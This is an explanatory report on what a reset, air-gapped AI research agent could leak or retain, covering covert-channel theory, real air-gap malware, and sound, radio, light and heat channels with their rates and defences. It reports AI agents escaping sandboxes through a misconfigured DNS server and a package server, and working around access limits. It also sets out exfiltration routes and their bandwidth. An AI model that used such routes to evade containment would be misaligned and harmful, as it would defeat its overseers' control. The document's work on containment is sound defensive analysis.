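# Can a periodically reset, air-gapped AI research agent still leak or retain information?

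## The isolated research agent: air gap, reset and export

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, running code, reading files and choosing its next step without a person directing each one. A research agent can design experiments, run them and write up the findings. An isolated research agent does this behind an air gap, meaning that its machines have no wired or wireless network connection to the outside. Operators isolate an agent mainly because it may handle material they want to keep secret, and because it may do harm if it reaches other people's systems.

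The agent works in cycles. Staff choose the model, a problem statement, datasets, software and perhaps a library of papers, and carry them by hand, for example on a disk, into a closed-off environment called the sandbox. The agent works there for a set period, called a run. When the run ends, people read what the agent has produced and approve some or all of it. The approved part, called the export, leaves the sandbox. Staff then reset the system by returning the agent and the machine to a fixed starting state, from which the next run begins.

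Resetting the language model is simple. Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, so whatever the agent learns during a run is held in its working text and the files it writes. Deleting both returns the model to its starting state, with no record of the previous day. The machine is harder to reset because disks, memory chips and the software inside individual devices also hold state.

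Such a system can fail in two ways. The first is a leak, in which information reaches someone outside by a route or in a form that the operators did not approve. A later reset cannot undo it. The second is persistence, in which information from one run reaches a later run that should have started clean, and an air gap does not prevent this.

Whether either failure matters depends a good deal on the amount of information involved. Suppose a laboratory gives its agent sole use of a machine for 24 hours, allows one export of at most 100 kilobytes at the end, and then resets the machine. One hundred kilobytes is 800,000 bits, or roughly 16,000 words of plain English, the length of a long research paper. Over the 86,400 seconds of the run, a hidden channel carrying one bit per second would move 10.8 kilobytes, about a ninth of the permitted export. That is too slow for a large dataset or a model's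 weights, but a 256-bit cryptographic key could leak within the day at only one bit every five and a half minutes.

### The confinement problem

The question of what a closed-off program can still leak goes back to the early 1970s, when many people's programs ran side by side on shared computers. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure that it passes nothing back to its owner. Lampson called constraining the service in this way the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would hold for any program, including a dishonest one. He also noted that leaks are harder to police than bad work, because a service that performs badly leaves the customer with incorrect outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally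 leaves no sign.

His list of possible leaks starts with a service that has its own memory, which can collect data and hand it over when its owner next calls it. The service can also write to a file that the owner can open, or send the owner a message through the operating system. Leaks through the bill for the service are harder to prevent, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can influence its contents. The service can also leak information through the load it puts on the computer, which any other program running at the same time can observe as a change in performance.

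Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it could not preserve information from one call to the next. The reset is an attempt to enforce that rule on a whole computer. He then considered total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, but rejected it as impractical because programs depend on an operating system that serves all users. An air-gapped machine with a single user avoids much of that objection because the operating system is isolated along with the agent. The operators can then concentrate on what enters and leaves the machine.

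The agent's export corresponds to the bill in Lampson's 1973 paper, but his solution doesn't work for it. Lampson proposed "masking", in which the caller, rather than the confined program, determines everything that goes into the channels leading out. This works for a bill because the caller can calculate the right amount from the owner's published specifications, so the service can't vary it. The operators can't determine a research result in advance, because they need the agent to produce it.

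The remaining option is to limit a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Lampson suggested this as a less demanding measure for customers willing to accept some leakage. The 100-kilobyte limit on the export applies this idea loosely. Lampson thought suitable restrictions on the form of bills could cut their hidden content to a few bits or tens of bits, while the example export can hold 800,000 bits.

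He also acknowledged that blocking every channel requires a complete list of them, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to draw one up for a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples covered only the kinds of channel he could think of.

### What a leak needs

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for routes "not intended for information transfer at all", such as system load, and put storage in a separate class. The term now covers any means of deliberate communication that a system's designers did not intend for communication. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria divided covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one party changes some stored state, such as whether a file exists or how much disk space is free, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and another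 measures the delay.

Unlike both, a side channel has no cooperating sender. It is an unintended effect of computation that reveals information to an observer. For example, an eavesdropper can work out what a computer is doing from its power consumption. Evidence that an agent is honest and has no wish to communicate would count against covert channels but not side channels, because an honest agent still draws power and gives off heat.

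The export falls outside these definitions because its designers intended it for communication. An agent could still misuse it through steganography, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content.

Noise does not close a channel. Lampson pointed out that a program can get information through reliably however small its effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero, though the rate may be very low. Information theory gives the rate. Suppose that a receiver takes one reading per second, each reading stands for a 0 or a 1, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The capacity in bits per reading is then

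C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

At *p* = 0.5 the receiver does no better than chance and the capacity is zero. At *p* = 0.45, where the receiver does only slightly better than chance, the capacity is about 0.0072 bits per reading. Over a 24-hour run that is about 620 bits, or fewer than 80 bytes, which is enough for two cryptographic keys but not for a dataset. A defender who cannot eliminate a channel can therefore still greatly reduce how much leaks through it by making it noisier or shortening the run.

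Any deliberate leak needs a sender that can affect something, a medium that carries the effect, and a receiver who can observe and interpret it. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, so looking for all three is a rough way to find possible leaks in the example laboratory.

| Route | What the agent would have to affect | Who would have to observe it | Position in the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
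| Approved export | Wording, figures or files in the results | A reader of the results | Open by design, up to 100 kilobytes per run |
| Physical effects | Heat, sound, light or radio emissions | A person or device within range | Depends on who and what is nearby |
| Shared hardware | The speed or state of a processor or disk | Another program on the same hardware | No other user's program during the run |
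| Leftover state | Anything that the reset fails to restore | A later run | Depends on how complete the reset is |

Lampson could assume that someone would receive the leaked data, because his service had an owner who wanted it. Spies who plant malicious software on an isolated network also know what they planted and what to watch for. A research agent may have no accomplice outside. If it then tried to signal by varying the speed of a cooling fan, no one would be listening for the signal, and anyone who happened to hear the fan would have no reason to think it meant something. This lack of a receiver protects against most of the physical routes, but accounts of air-gap attacks tend to leave it out because an outside attacker is part of their premise.

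The protection has gaps. Someone who tampered with the model or its inputs before they entered the laboratory would be a full accomplice. An outsider can spy on the building through a side channel without the agent's help. The export also reaches readers after every run without any prior arrangement, even if they don't know there is anything to find in it.

A network connection removes almost all of the protection. Many machines on the internet accept connections from anyone, so an agent that gets online does not need an accomplice to receive its data. An air gap removes both a fast medium and these ready-made receivers.

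An agent that retains information across a reset is leaking it to a later run. Lampson described an early version of this problem, in which a service collects data and waits for the next call. This is worse than an ordinary leak in one respect, because the receiver certainly exists. The laboratory itself starts the next run, on the same machine and usually with the same model. The two runs don't need an agreed code, since any model that opened a file that survived the reset could read a plain note in it.

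The laboratory supplies both the sender and the receiver, so the natural target is the medium between them, which the reset is meant to clear. The export limit also depends on the reset, because a cap of 100 kilobytes bounds what outsiders can learn from a single day's work only if each run starts clean.

### Offline environments in 2026

These questions became practical for AI developers in 2026. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had moved the training of its most advanced ("frontier") models off the live internet. Constantin reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) that the models now browse and search a cached copy of the web. This restriction will stay in place until the company has better safeguards.

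The change followed an incident on 20 September. During a training run, an in-house model got online through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. The model then communicated with an outside chatbot, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days, until 1 October. The chatbot is a good example of a receiver that already existed and didn't have to be set up for the model.

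The fullest description of the new design outside OpenAI's own pages is in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). OpenAI saved and indexed a large body of web pages so that models can practise searching and browsing real content without touching real sites. Programs that a model writes run in a container, which limits the files and processes they can reach. The container sits inside a lightweight virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Firewalls and access controls surround the physical server in case a model one day takes it over, and a monitoring system lets researchers pause the work and step in.

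WebArena, an independent research project, had already imitated the web for this purpose by packaging shopping sites, forums and other services for researchers to host themselves. It is new for a leading developer to apply the approach to all of its frontier training. Models in development also call for more care than released ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that they may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

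Agents in this offline environment have no live internet access, but the environment is not air-gapped because the infrastructure around them keeps some connections. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says the system still needs outside links to collect performance metrics, record logs and manage identity checks. Each of those links could carry information out of the environment. When OpenAI tested the new defences with its strongest models, the models found real flaws, including a way to signal between separate virtual machines. The company expects future models to find flaws that it does not yet know about.

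However, the links let people outside monitor the machine, and monitoring caught the September breach within minutes. A laboratory that cuts every link has to keep the logs, and the staff who read them, inside the air gap. That is an inconvenience for one machine and a 24-hour run, but it would be a far bigger undertaking for the clusters on which a company trains its largest models. Even partial measures have been expensive, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its raised security standards had brought great cost and delays to frontier research.

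Constantin reported that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported the same decision. That day Anthropic also published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where its Claude models had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its cut-off covers evaluations and OpenAI's rule covers frontier training, so neither is a general policy of keeping research agents offline.

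People outside the companies disagree about how much isolation is enough. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question in a blog post, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), in which he described himself as mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. His account of how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, illustrates the difference between an offline environment and an air gap. The agents got out through the only network route they were permitted, a server for fetching software packages.

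Soon after that break-in became public, some security practitioners went further and proposed air gaps. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said that developers should definitely consider one. Alspach wrote that this could mean running frontier models on dedicated infrastructure with no physical connection to the internet or other IT systems.

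Both men work for firms that sell security services, and both were reacting to a single incident in which agents travelled over a network. Their argument is strong against that kind of escape, because a server with no route out has no badly configured route for an agent to use. It is much weaker against the other routes in the example laboratory. People still approve the export and take it out, and the next run still starts on the same hardware.

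Government bodies have so far put more weight on controlled access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It then resumed most of its evaluation work. The need for realism applies less to a research agent that can work from a stored library, although such an agent lacks anything published since the library was last refreshed.

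On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, issued *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test AI agents' cyber abilities. It warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials. It also recommends advance tests of emergency shutdown procedures, the control that failed at OpenAI on 20 September.

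## How air-gapped networks have been breached in practice

The broadest survey of real attacks on air-gapped networks, by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), compared all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to attack such networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. ESET included only frameworks that had a hidden, offline way to communicate between the isolated machine and the attacker, either in both directions or only from the machine to the attacker.

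All 17 malware frameworks that ESET examined used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All attacked Windows computers and were built for spying, and at least one was also built for sabotage. ESET found no actual or suspected case of malware crossing the gap by a covert physical signal such as sound or radio. It attributed every framework to "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled groups that usually work for a state.

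Most of these attacks used what ESET calls connected frameworks. The attackers first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment or a link. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When that person later used the drive on an isolated machine, the malicious code ran, either through a flaw in Windows or because the user opened a disguised file. Stolen documents travelled back through the same storage channel, hidden on the drive until someone returned it to the connected computer.

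The rarer offline frameworks involved no internet-connected computer. The attackers prepared the drive themselves, and the evidence suggested that an operator or collaborator on site plugged it in and later retrieved the data.

### Stuxnet, ProjectSauron and Ramsay

Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, entered an air-gapped network and did not need to send anything back out to carry out its sabotage. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, operatives inserted a USB device containing the worm into a Windows system, which led to the destruction of many centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The worm reached a computer there in 2009, and a Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010.

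ProjectSauron, an espionage platform that became public in 2016, carried data out of air-gapped networks on specially prepared USB drives with a storage area that Windows did not display (Schneier, *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware*, 2016). Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) classes it as an offline framework, so the carrier was probably someone working with the attackers rather than an unwitting employee.

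ESET traced three versions of the Ramsay malware, compiled between September 2019 and March 2020, which gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder. Some versions also attached copies of the malware to programs on removable drives and shared network folders, according to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*. Employees who moved those programs between networks would have unknowingly carried Ramsay into the air-gapped one. ESET could not identify the component that sent the documents out or determine how the operators retrieved them, according to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "airgaps"*.

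### Cases since the 2021 review

In 2024 ESET described two more toolsets, both built by an espionage group called GoldenJackal. It used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other against a national government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years, given the resources each one takes.

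The embassy attack required a USB drive to cross the air gap four times. The drive first carried malware in, then brought out a description of the isolated machine, which the connected computer sent to the attackers. On its next visit, it carried in programs the attackers had chosen for that machine. It then had to carry the stolen documents out. The people moving the drive presumably thought they were transferring their own files. ESET never observed the component that copied documents from the isolated machine onto the drive, but inferred that one must exist.

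*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a later campaign that used a similar relay. The security company Zscaler discovered it in December 2025 and attributed it to APT37, a group backed by the North Korean state. One program spread the infection through removable drives, and another used the drives to carry commands in and data out. Kaspersky (2023) had earlier reported a worm that spread through removable drives and took data from air-gapped networks.

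The evidence for a Chinese case is weaker. In August 2025 IBM's researchers found SnakeDisk, a USB worm aimed at computers in Thailand. Mühr and Chung suggested in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* that the attackers may have been trying to reach air-gapped government systems, but they inferred this from the worm's design and the country it targeted.

These cases involve new groups and targets but no new medium. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (July 2026) still contrasted a laboratory radio technique with real-world attacks, which often use USB drives.

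### Why getting out is harder than getting in

An attacker has to get into an air-gapped network only once, and can infect many drives and wait for someone to carry one to the right machine. Stolen files have to be carried out repeatedly, and each batch must return to a computer the attackers control or to their collaborator. Every crossing also gives someone another chance to inspect the drive.

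About half of the frameworks in ESET's review could only send information out. Their operators could not send new instructions or updates, so the malware could perform only the tasks written into it beforehand, usually surveying the machine and collecting files. Two-way frameworks avoid this problem, but their speed depends on how often people move the drive. If an employee took a drive infected by GoldenJackal in and out once a week, the first documents would reach the attackers at least a week after the infection.

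### Do attackers prefer the approved route?

Attackers may use whatever route an organisation has approved for moving files. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) provides the most direct support for this. A government body in Southeast Asia had developed a USB drive for moving files securely between sensitive machines. Attackers put malicious code into the drive's access-management software. The code stole confidential files from the drive's protected section and spread to other drives of the same type.

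Attackers also look for less guarded ways into isolated networks. Trend Micro observed a group called Tropic Trooper moving from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. The group knew that a military may first check USB drives on a quarantined machine, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security.

ESET's figures are less direct evidence because not every USB drive was approved; the operators of offline frameworks brought their own. In the 17 cases, information crossed on storage that people carried, only sometimes with official permission.

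The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and air-gapped machines can't send them. ESET acknowledges this as a significant blind spot. Investigators are therefore more likely to notice an attack that also infects a connected computer, as most USB attacks do. Malware that sent a radio signal to a receiver in a van outside the building might not infect any connected computer.

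Even USB attacks can go undiscovered for years. SecurityWeek dates one framework, USBStealer, to 2005, nine years before its first public description. Three of the 17 frameworks come from Vault 7, a set of leaked CIA documents, and ESET has never found a sample of them. Another leak, from the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, revealed a National Security Agency product called Cottonmouth, which hid a radio transmitter in USB equipment to communicate with software on air-gapped machines. At least one agency therefore considered radio worth developing for this purpose, but Cottonmouth requires someone to plant altered hardware, so it is not a precedent for software that signals through an unmodified computer.

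The best-known claim that malware has signalled through ordinary hardware outside a laboratory concerns BadBIOS. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu said he had found malware that passed information between computers by ultrasound, using their speakers and microphones. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that such signalling is possible. But when Ruiu released data that he believed would demonstrate the infection, analysts found only normal data, and no one has since confirmed that BadBIOS existed.

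Seventeen cases are too few to rule out much. If 16% of all attacks on air-gapped networks used sound, radio or another emission, a random sample of 17 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). If investigators were also only a tenth as likely to discover those attacks as others, the chance of finding none would be about 5% even if emissions were used in about two-thirds of all attacks.

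That is an upper limit, not an estimate. A USB drive holds gigabytes and needs no special receiver near the target, so spies have good practical reasons to favour it. No known attack has used an emission channel, which is fair evidence that such attacks are uncommon but only weakly suggests that none has happened.

### The research agent starts inside

A research agent doesn't have to break into the sandbox, because the laboratory puts it there. Much of the defensive advice that ESET (2021) issued with its review is about preventing entry, such as keeping email off connected computers, disabling USB ports and cleaning drives before they go into an isolated machine. These measures still protect against an outsider who tampers with the disks that staff carry in, but they do little to stop a leak that begins with the agent.

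Getting information out is also easier for the agent. Spies had to wait for someone to move a drive, whereas laboratory staff take out an export after every run and give it to people who want to read it. GoldenJackal's operators needed several crossings because they had to learn about the machine before they could send suitable programs. An agent can examine the machine and write its own programs, so it needs only the final crossing. Having no way to receive instructions would therefore limit an agent much less than it limited the one-way frameworks.

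The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also escaped through a permitted route, although over a network. This was the only permitted route they had, so we can infer little about which routes agents prefer. But the incident shows that agents can escape through a permitted route without a human attacker directing them.

The spies in these cases, however, knew where to look for the data, while an agent acting alone has no partner outside. If it hid a file on the export disk, probably no one would open it, and staff who came across it would have a reason to investigate. The espionage cases apply much better to an agent that an outsider has tampered with beforehand.

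The 100-kilobyte limit on the example laboratory's export covers only the data staff know they are carrying, and ProjectSauron's drives held storage that Windows did not display. Staff would therefore need to copy the approved files onto a disk that the agent has never been able to write to. Reusing a disk to carry files in both directions could also defeat the reset, because anything hidden on it during one run could return to the sandbox with the inputs for the next, even if the laboratory had wiped the machine thoroughly. Using a new disk for each transfer would prevent that, as would a device that lets data flow only one way, provided that no disk still travels in the other direction.

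## Sound, light, heat and radio emissions as channels

A working computer affects the room around it, even when a laboratory controls every disk that crosses the air gap. Its fans make noise, its status lights flicker, its chips give off heat, and its electric currents produce radio waves and magnetic fields. Software can influence most of these effects, because a more demanding program makes the computer draw more power.

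Researchers have been turning such effects into covert channels since the 1990s. In most of their experiments, a program on the isolated computer varies something physical, and a nearby receiver records the changes and recovers the message. Many of the best-known examples come from Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes transmission as the last of three stages, after an attacker has infected the network and collected the data. A research agent would begin at the last stage, so the experiments are useful mainly for estimating how much it could send, how far the signal would travel and what someone would need to receive it.

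### Sound

Speakers are the obvious way to send data by sound. In 2013, Hanspach and Goetz used built-in speakers and microphones to send data between laptops 19.7 metres apart at 20 bits per second, at pitches near the upper limit of human hearing. Secure sites often ban speakers for this reason, so later researchers looked for other computer parts that make noise.

A cooling fan's pitch and loudness rise with its speed. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, varied the speed of a desktop computer's fans and recorded the sound on a smartphone. They reached 900 bits per hour at one metre and 600 bits per hour at four and eight metres, in a room with seven workstations and the air conditioning on. They calculated these rates from eight-bit test patterns, which are weak evidence of how many errors a long message would contain. Anyone in the room might also hear the fans change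 speed.

Mechanical hard disks can leak data faster. In *DiskFiltration* (2016), Guri, Solewicz and colleagues used the noise of a disk's moving arm to send 180 bits per minute to a smartphone up to two metres away. Solid-state drives have no moving parts and make almost no noise, so replacing the hard disk with one closes this channel.

Power supplies are harder to do without. Their transformers and capacitors vibrate slightly as the current through them switches on and off, and the processor's workload affects the switching. In *POWER-SUPPLaY*, Guri (2020) found that an ordinary program with no special permissions could send data as sound by changing the processor's workload. A small desktop computer reached 50 bits per second at one metre, with up to 10% of the bits wrong. At a 10% error rate, the capacity formula for a noisy channel gives a maximum of about 27 reliable bits per second.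 Another computer managed 5 bits per second at six metres, with about 1% wrong.

### Radio waves and magnetic fields

Computers emit radio waves because the electric currents inside them keep changing. *Whispering devices*, a survey of unwanted emissions, rates the electromagnetic ones as the most critical.

*COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) used the power supply's radio emissions instead of its sound. The receiver was a phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna. Three desktop workstations each sent up to 1,000 bits per second, with between 0.8% and 1.8% of the bits wrong. The signals from two of the workstations were still detectable at two metres, but the third's had faded almost completely by 80 centimetres, and a small Raspberry Pi computer worked only at very close range.

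Signals from the cable between a computer and its monitor can travel much further. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made video cables emit signals that ordinary commercial LoRa receivers could read. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio system that many sensors use. Indoors, they sent 21,600 bits per second over 10 metres, and only slightly less over 40 metres with one type of cable. Outdoors, they reached 87.5 metres at a slower rate. The signal also passed through a concrete outside wall 30 centimetres thick. The long-range version was less dependable, and its success rate fell sharply for messages longer than 40 bits. The channel still works when the monitor is off, but it requires a video cable.

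The fastest channel in Sun and colleagues' comparison of earlier work is BitJabber, which uses radio emissions from a computer's memory. It sent 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second to a receiver less than three metres away. The receiver was a software-defined radio, which a computer can tune to many kinds of signal.

Newer channels are not necessarily faster. In *SPECTER* (October 2026), Choi, Jung and Yoon described a channel that switches the power or state of devices plugged into a USB port. They picked up its radio signal with an antenna touching the USB cable, but did not measure reception from further away.

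Currents also produce magnetic fields, which a program can vary by changing the processor's workload. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) sent up to 40 bits per second to a magnetic sensor 100 to 150 centimetres away. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts its strength to an eighth. A smartphone's built-in magnetic sensor can also serve as a receiver, at up to 5 bits per second according to Choi and colleagues' review of earlier channels.

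All of these channels need a program that sends on purpose. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) instead studied a side channel, recording the radio emissions of a graphics card (GPU) as it ran a small language model normally. From a metre away, through glass, they detected signals that depended on the model's weights. They needed two million recordings to narrow down one of the model's weights, of which there are about a billion, and they assumed that they already knew seven others in the same calculation. They describe exploiting the leak at this distance as "not yet practical". However, the recordings clearly showed how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model had generated. A thief who wanted a modified version of a public model would need only the weights that its developer had changed.

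*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a way to recover a whole model by radio, but the attacker must first build a hidden circuit into the hardware. The device must also already have a wireless connection, so the attack does not apply to an air-gapped machine.

Radio can carry information inwards too. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, tested 14 small electronic devices that had no radio, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone. All of them picked up radio signals through their ordinary wiring. One circuit board received 1,000 bits per second without errors from 20 metres away. An outsider could use such a channel to send instructions to tampered-with software inside the air gap. The software needs low-level control of the receiving chip, though, and Staat and colleagues tested embedded devices, not servers.

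### Light

Software could use any light it controls to signal to a camera or a person who can see it. LED-it-GO, one of the optical channels that *SmartAttack* (2025) reviews, uses a hard drive's activity light. It reached 4,000 bits per second in 2017, too fast for the human eye to follow. An ordinary video camera, at 30 or 60 frames per second, would also miss most of the changes, so the receiver would need a faster light sensor.

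Slower signals need no equipment. Choi and colleagues turned a USB mouse on and off from a Windows laptop and read the message from its light at one bit per second. A webcam's light carried a quarter of a bit per second. None of the five kinds of device they tried on a desktop running Ubuntu Linux gave a usable signal.

Optical channels are much easier to block than radio because they usually need a clear line of sight. A solid door or opaque tape over the light can block them.

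### Heat

A busy processor warms the air and equipment around it, and most computers contain temperature sensors. *SmartAttack* also describes BitWhisper, which used these sensors to pass messages in both directions between two adjacent computers. BitWhisper needs no added hardware, but it is slow because computers take time to warm up and cool down. Choi and colleagues give its rate as 1 to 8 bits per hour, and Staat and colleagues give its maximum range as 40 centimetres.

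### How long a leak would take

The published rates range from a few bits per hour to hundreds of thousands per second. The table shows how long different channels would take to send a 256-bit cryptographic key and a terabyte, which is roughly the size of a language model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. The last column shows the most each channel could send in the example laboratory's 24-hour run.

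| Channel | Highest reported rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper (heat) | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years | 24 bytes |
| Fansmitter (fan noise) | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years | 2.7 kilobytes |
| ODINI (magnetic field) | 40 bits per second | 6.4 seconds | 6,300 years | 432 kilobytes |
| COVID-bit (power-supply radio) | 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | 250 years | 10.8 megabytes |
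| LED-it-GO (drive light) | 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | 63 years | 43 megabytes |
| TEMPEST-LoRa (video cable) | 21,600 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 12 years | 233 megabytes |
| BitJabber (memory radio) | 300,000 bits per second | Under 0.001 seconds | 10 months | 3.2 gigabytes |

These figures overstate the channels' performance because they are based on the highest laboratory rate continuing without a break, and leave out the extra bits needed to mark the start of a message or correct errors.

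Even so, every channel in the table except BitWhisper could send a cryptographic key well within one run, though none could send a terabyte. The main danger is therefore to short secrets such as keys and passwords, and a laboratory that keeps none of these on the agent's machine faces much less risk.

The faster channels could leak files of intermediate size. At full speed, COVID-bit could send about 10 megabytes in a day, a hundred times the laboratory's 100-kilobyte export limit and enough for many reports and a good deal of source code. BitJabber could send a one-gigabyte model in under seven and a half hours, if someone kept a receiver within three metres for that long.

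### Would these channels work in a data centre?

Most of the experiments used desktop computers in offices or laboratories. A server in a data centre may lack the parts that some channels need. Servers generally have no speakers and often run without a monitor, and many use solid-state drives. Some AI servers also use liquid cooling, which reduces the need for fans.

Background noise would also hinder the acoustic channels. Guri and colleagues note in *Fansmitter* that more of it lowers the transmission rate. Their test room had seven workstations, whereas a server room may have hundreds of fans running.

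The agent's software must also be able to control the component. Changing a fan's speed usually requires a special driver or access to the computer's firmware, and Choi and colleagues' USB channel needs administrator rights. Operators can block both kinds of access by running the agent in a properly configured virtual machine. But they must let it use the processor, because research requires calculation, and several channels need nothing else. When Guri ran the COVID-bit program inside a virtual machine, the signal weakened by 2 to 8 decibels, leaving roughly a sixth to two-thirds of its power.

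There is little evidence from servers. Guri included one in the *POWER-SUPPLaY* tests, but its sound was weak and he left it out of the later measurements of distance and errors. The radio signal in *COVID-bit*, however, grew stronger when more processor cores generated it, and servers often have more cores than desktops. Results from desktops may therefore overstate some risks for servers and understate others.

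AI hardware is another possible source of signals, because GPUs draw a lot of power and often work together in large numbers. *Bit2Watt* (2026) suggests that a program could vary this demand to create a pattern in a data centre's power use or electromagnetic interference, which an attacker could then measure. If the signal travelled along the power lines, the receiver might not have to be near the server. An earlier channel called PowerHammer sent data through mains wiring, at 10 or 1,000 bits per second according to Choi and colleagues.

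Server racks suit BitWhisper better than offices do because the machines sit very close together. But the neighbouring server has to run software that records the temperature, and the data can leave the building only if that server has an outside connection. An isolated server should therefore not share a rack with connected ones.

An agent with no accomplice would still lack a receiver. LoRa receivers are a partial exception because they are already running, and Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could use other people's. But someone outside would still have to arrange to get the message and know what it meant.

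A small laboratory may be more exposed than a data centre. A desktop workstation in a quiet office, with a monitor attached and a corridor on the other side of the wall, closely resembles the conditions in which these channels worked.

### How realistic are the demonstrations?

A person who can bring a receiver within two metres of a secret computer may have an easier way to steal its data. In *COVID-bit*, Guri lists insiders who stole data, including a worker who took nuclear submarine designs out on a memory card hidden in a peanut butter sandwich. A 16-gigabyte card holds as much as the COVID-bit attack could send in about four years. The known attacks on air-gapped networks also relied on removable media.

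However, the person with the receiver can stay outside the secure room. In Guri's scenario, the insider or visitor stands behind a wall in a less secure area, where guards might never search people for a memory card. Emissions are therefore most useful to a spy who can get near the computer but not touch it, and who wants a small amount of information.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate error rates systematically and that the USB signals could produce visible notifications or interrupt the devices. Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They tested eight displays from seven manufacturers and several brands of cable, and all of them emitted usable signals. They also measured reception in a real office and through walls.

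Governments evidently thought deliberate emissions were possible long before most of these experiments. A US National Security Agency document, partly declassified in 1999, uses the code word TEAPOT for the study and control of deliberately provoked emissions. This shows official concern, but not that anyone had used the technique successfully.

The threat is realistic enough to plan for if a laboratory expects a well-equipped spy to target its keys, but it is unlikely to come from an agent acting alone. Most of these channels work in one direction, so the agent would not know whether anyone had received the message.

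### Shielding, distance and bans on devices

The oldest defences come from military and intelligence agencies. TEMPEST is the usual name for the standards that the United States and NATO developed to limit what an eavesdropper can learn from electronic equipment. Much of the detail remains secret. The standards cap the strength of information-carrying signals that equipment may emit, and they sort equipment into zones by the size of the surrounding area that the operator must control. A related rule, red/black separation, keeps systems that handle unencrypted secrets apart from those that handle only encrypted data.

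Removing unnecessary parts is the least expensive countermeasure. A laboratory can take out speakers and mechanical disks, unplug the video cable during a run and cover the status lights. These steps close several channels completely, including the longest-range one in the table.

Phones, smartwatches and cameras should stay outside the room. *SmartAttack* demonstrated an air-gap attack using a smartwatch, so banning only phones is not enough. Such bans work well against a device infected without its owner's knowledge, but less well against an insider who ignores the rules or a receiver hidden in the room or built into equipment before delivery.

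An exclusion zone helps against all of these receivers if staff can search the whole area. A ten-metre zone would exceed the tested range of every channel in the table except the video cable. But better equipment can extend the published ranges. Guri used better antennas to detect the COVID-bit signal six metres away, three times the distance in the paper's title. Sun and colleagues extended their range from 87.5 to 132 metres with a software-defined radio. A zone of that size would include neighbouring properties around most city offices.

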